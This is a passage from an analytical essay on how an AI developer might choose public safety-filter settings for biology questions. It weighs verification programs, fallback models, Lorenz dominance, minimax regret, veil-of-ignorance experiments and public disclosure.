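Limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations excluded every laboratory abroad, whatever its record. Some of the researchers with the best reason to study cobra toxins work on antivenom in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where most snakebite deaths occur, and the limit excluded them too. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners. But government involvement means that a researcher's access can depend on relations between countries, which have little to do with whether that researcher is dangerous.

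Eligibility rules can also exclude people who don't belong to an institution. Another Anthropic scheme, which offers scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, accepts applications only from principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, and their equivalents at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes. Approved investigators can add members of their labs, so a doctoral student can get in through a supervisor, but an independent researcher or a two-person start-up doesn't qualify. The scheme lowers the price and doesn't loosen any biology filter, so its rules aren't evidence of whom the Life Sciences Verification Program turns away. But a safety program would have similar reasons to prefer institutions, because they can vouch for their members and have reputations to lose.

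The burden of proof also falls unevenly on people who do qualify. If applying costs a user c in time and trouble, and verification would improve each of n requests by v, the user gains from applying only if

$$nv>c .$$

Verified users will tend to be heavy users, while people with occasional needs remain subject to the public filter. A drug company with thousands of requests will fill in almost any verification form, but a schoolteacher who wants one good explanation of how a toxin works won't, even if that answer would be worth more to her than any single answer is to the company.

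Some insiders got access without having to apply. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results that Anthropic obtained with its own Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking customers from using its most capable model for life-science research. Using Mythos 5.1, the company later produced working binders in nearly 50% of attempts across 12 targets, where 10–15% is typical. It is sensible to test a model before outsiders get it, because somebody has to measure what it can do. But if the advantage is as large as it appears, another laboratory could miss a discovery because it was left out for a few months.

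An operator can make exclusion less arbitrary by publishing how many people apply, how many it admits, how long decisions take, and how the results vary by country and type of institution. It could also accept several kinds of proof, such as a publication record or a recommendation from a verified colleague. Each would need its own protection against impostors, since a reference is much easier to forge than a university affiliation.

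### Better filters, better fallbacks

The August update and the verification programs solve different problems. A better classifier moves the safety-helpfulness frontier for everyone, including a student or a patient who has never heard of a verification program, and nobody has to reveal who they are. Trusted access moves some users to a different frontier and leaves the public one unchanged.

A classifier can only use differences that appear in the conversation. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers disguise their work as ordinary research. If an honest scientist and an attacker send the same words, retraining cannot separate them. Information about the sender is one of the few things that can. A patient's question about lab results, however, is clearly harmless from the text alone, so asking for credentials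 would burden the patient and add almost no safety.

A company can also improve the model that answers blocked requests. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's biology fallback, and it still has that role for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The scores on Terminal-Bench-Science show what has happened to the gap:

| Public model | Its score | Score of Opus 5, the biology fallback | Gap, in percentage points |
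|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | 29.0% | −4.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 29.0% | 23.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | 29.0% | 45.6 |

The first gap is within the test's margin of error, so on this measure a blocked user of Fable 5 was not measurably worse off being sent to Opus 5. Two releases later, the fallback scores less than half as high as the main model. The test covers several sciences, so the gap for biology alone may differ. But a false refusal that hurts users little today can hurt them much more later simply because the main model improves.

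Opus 5.5, which is generally available, scored 58.7% on the same test with its safeguards on. An unverified biologist may therefore do better using Opus 5.5 than asking Fable 5.2 and being sent to Opus 5. Making Opus 5.5 the fallback would help people who can't get verified, provided its biology safeguards are strict enough for the requests that Fable 5.2 redirects.

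## How can a setting be chosen when people disagree about the rule?

Verification and better filters reduce the conflict between groups but don't end it. The operator still needs a public setting, and its engineers, customers and critics may each want a different rule for choosing one. Some settings would be rejected under every rule, so the operator can discard those before the disagreement is resolved.

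### What follows without agreement

Supporters of the utilitarian sum and of maximin share two premises: more help is better than less, and a gain counts for at least as much when it goes to someone worse served. In 1983 the economist Anthony Shorrocks worked out how much follows from these premises alone. His test, generalized Lorenz dominance, sorts n users from worst-served to best-served, adds up the helpfulness of the first k, and divides by the whole population:

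$$GL\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_i .$$

One setting dominates another if its total is never lower and is higher for at least one k. In the invented example three points are enough, because everyone in a group has the same level:

| Setting | Worst-served 5% | Worst-served 20% | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.145 | **0.913** |
| B | 0.030 | **0.159** | 0.895 |
| C | **0.0375** | 0.1575 | 0.8295 |
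| D | 0.035 | 0.140 | 0.700 |

C is ahead of D at every point, so D can be eliminated. A, B and C remain options because each is ahead of the other two at one or more points.

The rules in earlier sections depend on different parts of this curve. The utilitarian sum is its end point, maximin depends only on its start, and the Gini-discounted average is twice the area under it. Economists had mainly used the original Lorenz curve to describe inequality, but it also gives exactly the rankings on which a class of welfare functions agrees (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990). Shorrocks extended the result to distributions with different totals. If two curves cross, some rules in the class favour one setting and some favour the other, so the two premises can't determine which setting to choose.

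*Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005), a training manual for the United Nations' food agency, shows why the test uses totals instead of shares. Among five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, cutting the richest person's income to 13 gives everyone else a larger share, so the ordinary Lorenz curve improves. The generalized curve, which uses totals, gets worse because one person lost income and nobody gained any.

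The Pareto principle had already ruled out D, but the Lorenz test can also settle some cases where one group loses. Suppose engineers found a change to A that lowered helpfulness by 0.01 for general users and raised it by 0.20 for biologists. This isn't a Pareto improvement, since general users lose. But A's three totals would rise to 0.020, 0.155 and 0.915, so utilitarians, prioritarians and supporters of maximin would all make the change.

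Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* cites a study of two international data sets in which the test ranked about 82–84% of the pairs. The test will probably rank a smaller share of pairs of safety settings, because an operator that has already discarded the wasteful settings is comparing options that each help some users at the expense of others. The test also takes the helpfulness scale as given, so it can't resolve a dispute over whether an answer is worth more to a biologist than to anyone else.

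Sampling error can make dominance uncertain too. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide formulas for testing whether one distribution dominates another. In the example, C's lead over D among biologists is only 0.05. With 100 test requests per setting, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The operator would need about 1,250 requests per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of that size.

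### Choosing among A, B and C

On the prioritarian scores given earlier, A scores best when ε is below about 0.7, B when it is between about 0.7 and 8.4, and C when it is higher. Two people who disagree about whether ε should be 1 or 3 can therefore both accept B.

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) propose giving decision-makers a short list of options. For every ε from zero to infinity, the list must include an option that scores at least a chosen fraction of the best possible score at that ε. Their algorithm starts at a very high ε and adds the best option there to the list. It then lowers ε as far as it can while guaranteeing that this option still meets the target, adds the best option at the new ε, and repeats until ε reaches zero.

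The researchers tested this on an Indian health programme that has to decide which mothers its staff should phone each week. A single policy reached at least 92.4% of the best score at every ε they checked, and a pair of policies reached 98.2%. The best score here is the best among a fixed set of policies the researchers had already trained, so a better policy outside that set would lower these percentages.

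In the invented example, C alone reaches at least 90% of the best score at every ε, and B and C together reach 98%. The operator could therefore drop A and lose little under any of these rules. B alone stays within 3% of the best score for every ε up to 10 but reaches only 80% of it under maximin.

A short list still leaves a choice. One way to make it is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty. Here the uncertainty is about which rule is right. A setting's regret under a rule r is the gap between its score and the best score available under that rule, and the operator picks the setting s whose largest regret is smallest:

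$$R(s)=\max_{r}\Big[\max_{t}W_r(t)-W_r(s)\Big].$$

For the prioritarian rules, the score $W_r$ is the equally distributed equivalent, so all the regrets are in units of helpfulness.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 0.018 | 0.084 |
| Prioritarian, ε = 1 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Prioritarian, ε = 2 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Maximin | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Largest regret, all four rules | 0.550 | 0.150 | **0.084** |
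| Largest regret without maximin | 0.087 | **0.018** | 0.084 |

C is chosen if maximin is on the list of rules, and B if it isn't. Choosing the list is therefore a value judgment, even if the arithmetic afterwards is neutral. If the list contains every ε from zero up to some limit, the setting with the smallest maximum regret is A for limits below about 1.1, B for limits between 1.1 and about 15, and C for higher limits. At an ε of 15, an operator would take 600 answers from users at 0.92 to provide one more to a user at 0.60. Few people would endorse that trade, which is a reason to leave such rules off the list.

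Averaging the scores gives extreme rules less influence. With equal weight on all four rules, B averages 0.818, C 0.809 and A 0.698, so B wins even though C has the lowest maximum regret. C overtakes B only when maximin's weight reaches about 30%. But an average depends on how many similar rules are on the list. Someone who favored B could raise its average by adding ε = 1.5 and ε = 2.5 as separate entries, without changing any setting's maximum regret. Different methods for handling disagreement can therefore select different settings, and people may disagree about which method to use.

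An operator may also have revealed its own rule already. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) gives guarantees for estimating a decision-maker's rule from past decisions, within the same family of power means. An operator that keeps turning down moves like the one from A to B is acting as though its ε were below 0.7, whatever its published principles may be. (Commercial motives could produce the same record.)

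### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reports an experimental test of Rawls's prediction. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports on 98 such experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

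Groups of five students discussed four principles for distributing income: the highest average, the highest minimum, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. In most sessions, the experimenters then randomly assigned each student a place in a distribution that fitted the group's choice and paid them accordingly.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four picked the average with a floor, ten picked the plain average, and only one picked the highest minimum. Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous decision, 76 reached one. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters stopped the discussion after five minutes.

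The groups agreed less about where to put the floor. The average floor was between $10,269 and $11,272 a year at the three North American universities, slightly above the experiment's poverty line of $10,000, but $19,733 in Warsaw. The level of the floor matters as much to an AI operator as the principle, since a floor of 0.50 leads to setting B and a floor of 0.70 leads to setting C.

The students' reasons don't all apply to AI either. Many rejected the highest minimum because they thought generous support would weaken the incentive to work. Answering more of a biologist's questions has no such effect. The students also weren't offered a prioritarian rule, so some may have chosen the floor as the nearest substitute.

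Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied which principle people choose for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose fields differed in quality, and chose whether an AI assistant should help the players who started at the greatest disadvantage or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

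| Study | People recruited | Version of the experiment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

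The odds ratio is the odds that people choose to help the disadvantaged when behind the veil, divided by the odds that they do so without it. If 50% chose to help without the veil, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind it. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and both estimates are much lower than the first.

Participants later got a new field and could choose again. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by doing so, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil didn't make people more likely to keep the choice to maximise (29% against 33%).

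Study 5 suggests that much of the effect depends on wording. Participants saw the same charts of who would get what, but no description that mentioned disadvantage, and the veil made no clear difference. The sample was small, but study 4 found an effect with about as many people. An operator that asks the public about "protecting the worst-served" might therefore get a different answer from one that shows only the numbers. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer participants a floor, which was the favourite option in the earlier experiments, and they recommend testing one.

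Other research suggests that a veil of ignorance doesn't always lead people to the same rule. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that the veil made people more utilitarian in several dilemmas, including ones about medical care, self-driving car policy and a real donation to charity. The veil seems to make people more impartial, and what impartial people choose depends on their options.

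Some disagreement also persists among impartial people. UniDistance, a Swiss university, describes an experiment in which stating moral views behind a veil of ignorance made people less selfish but made their fairness judgments differ more. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) reports that people fall into distinct types, some favouring equality and others total wealth, and that a person's type is unrelated to their attitude to risk. This counts against the theory that people choose equality behind a veil only because they fear ending up at the bottom.

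People may also judge harms differently from benefits. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants decided whether harm should fall on one person or on a group. In 59% of trials they spread it across the group, even though this increased the total harm. An operator that surveys people only about helpfulness may therefore learn little about how they would weigh harm to the victims of misuse.

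### AI panels as a substitute

Language models could be an unreliable substitute for people, though asking them would be cheap. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the floor experiment with groups of AI agents playing the students. The average with a floor won in 29 of 33 AI groups, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups they used as a baseline.

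The match weakened when the set-up changed. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest minimum, but with American models only 4 did. Groups working in English agreed on the floor in 30 of 34 cases, while those working in Spanish did so in 17 and reached no agreement in 15. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment. An operator could get such a panel to choose the highest minimum or a floor by picking the model, so the panel shouldn't replace people.

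### Who should decide?

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that developers shouldn't simply build in their own moral preferences. Developers know the most about what each setting does and are responsible for the product. But they also gain from settings that please their largest customers, and don't bear most of the harm from misuse.

Customers know what they lose when the system refuses a request, but a vote among all users would select A, as in the earlier voting example. People who never use the system would have no vote, although some of them might be victims of an attack or patients waiting for a drug. Regulators can represent these people, but they may know little about the filters and be slow to respond to a new model.

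Rawls's readers disagree about whether private companies have to follow principles of justice. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* says that some apply those principles only to institutions with legal power to coerce, while others apply them to any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. On the narrower view, a regulator would have to justify its choice to biologists on grounds of justice, but a company would only have to deal with them honestly. The case for public involvement gets stronger as people come to depend on a few AI systems for work and education.

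Dividing the decision among several parties is more practical than giving all of it to one. Regulators have the best claim to set the ceiling on expected harm, since the public bears that harm. Affected groups are well placed to say which users belong together and how losing an answer affects them. Virologists, for example, could have done this when the operator counted them with other biologists. A public panel could then choose the floor or the value of ε, and the developer would look for the best setting within those limits.

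Such a panel needs a concrete question. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Votes on general principles show what people value but not how much of one value they would give up for another. A panel shown the numbers for A, B and C would have to make that trade-off.

Random selection can also miss the people with the most at stake. A panel of 20 users has a 36% chance of including no biologists, so the operator would have to invite some as witnesses or reserve places for them.

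The result also depends on the voting method. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an option can change the outcome of a Borda count. Suppose 60 people prefer an average with a floor to leximin and 40 prefer the reverse, so the floor wins. Plain maximin is then added to the ballot, and everyone ranks it just below leximin. With two points for first place and one for second, leximin now wins by 140 points to 120, even though nobody has changed their preference between leximin and the floor.

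The operator can fix the rule before testing, as an evaluator should do with benchmark weights. This reproduces one feature of the veil of ignorance without needing a panel, because the operator chooses the rule before seeing the test results. The operator will still have some idea of who is likely to lose, however.

### What a developer could publish

Outsiders can check the choice only if they have the numbers behind it. For the invented example, a useful disclosure would fit in a short table:

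| Item | Entry if the operator chooses B | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups and their sizes | General users 80%, second-language users 15%, biologists 5% | Look for hidden subgroups and try other weights |
| Results by group | Helpfulness under A, B, C and D | See what each group gained or lost |
| Uncertainty | Biologists at 0.60, give or take 0.10, from 100 requests | Judge whether a difference could be luck |
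| Treatment of refusals | Every refusal counts as a failure, with no fallback | Compare the figures with another company's |
| Expected harm | Equal for all four settings, with the method of estimation | Challenge the estimate |
| Rule | Prioritarian with ε = 1, fixed before testing | Hold the operator to it next time |
| Sensitivity | B wins for any ε from 0.7 to 8.4 | See whether a different ε would change the choice |

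The rejected settings belong in the disclosure because it can't be seen from B's own figures that biologists could have had 0.75 under another setting. The sensitivity range may be the most useful entry for critics, who can use it to check whether their disagreement about ε would change the chosen setting and is therefore worth arguing about. Raising ε to 2 wouldn't change the setting, but using a utilitarian rule would.

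If the operator published everything, attackers could use detailed refusal rates by topic to find loose filters, and figures for a very small group could expose its members. The operator could instead publish results for broad groups and give the finer breakdown to an outside auditor, who would confirm that the averages did not hide any badly served subgroup.
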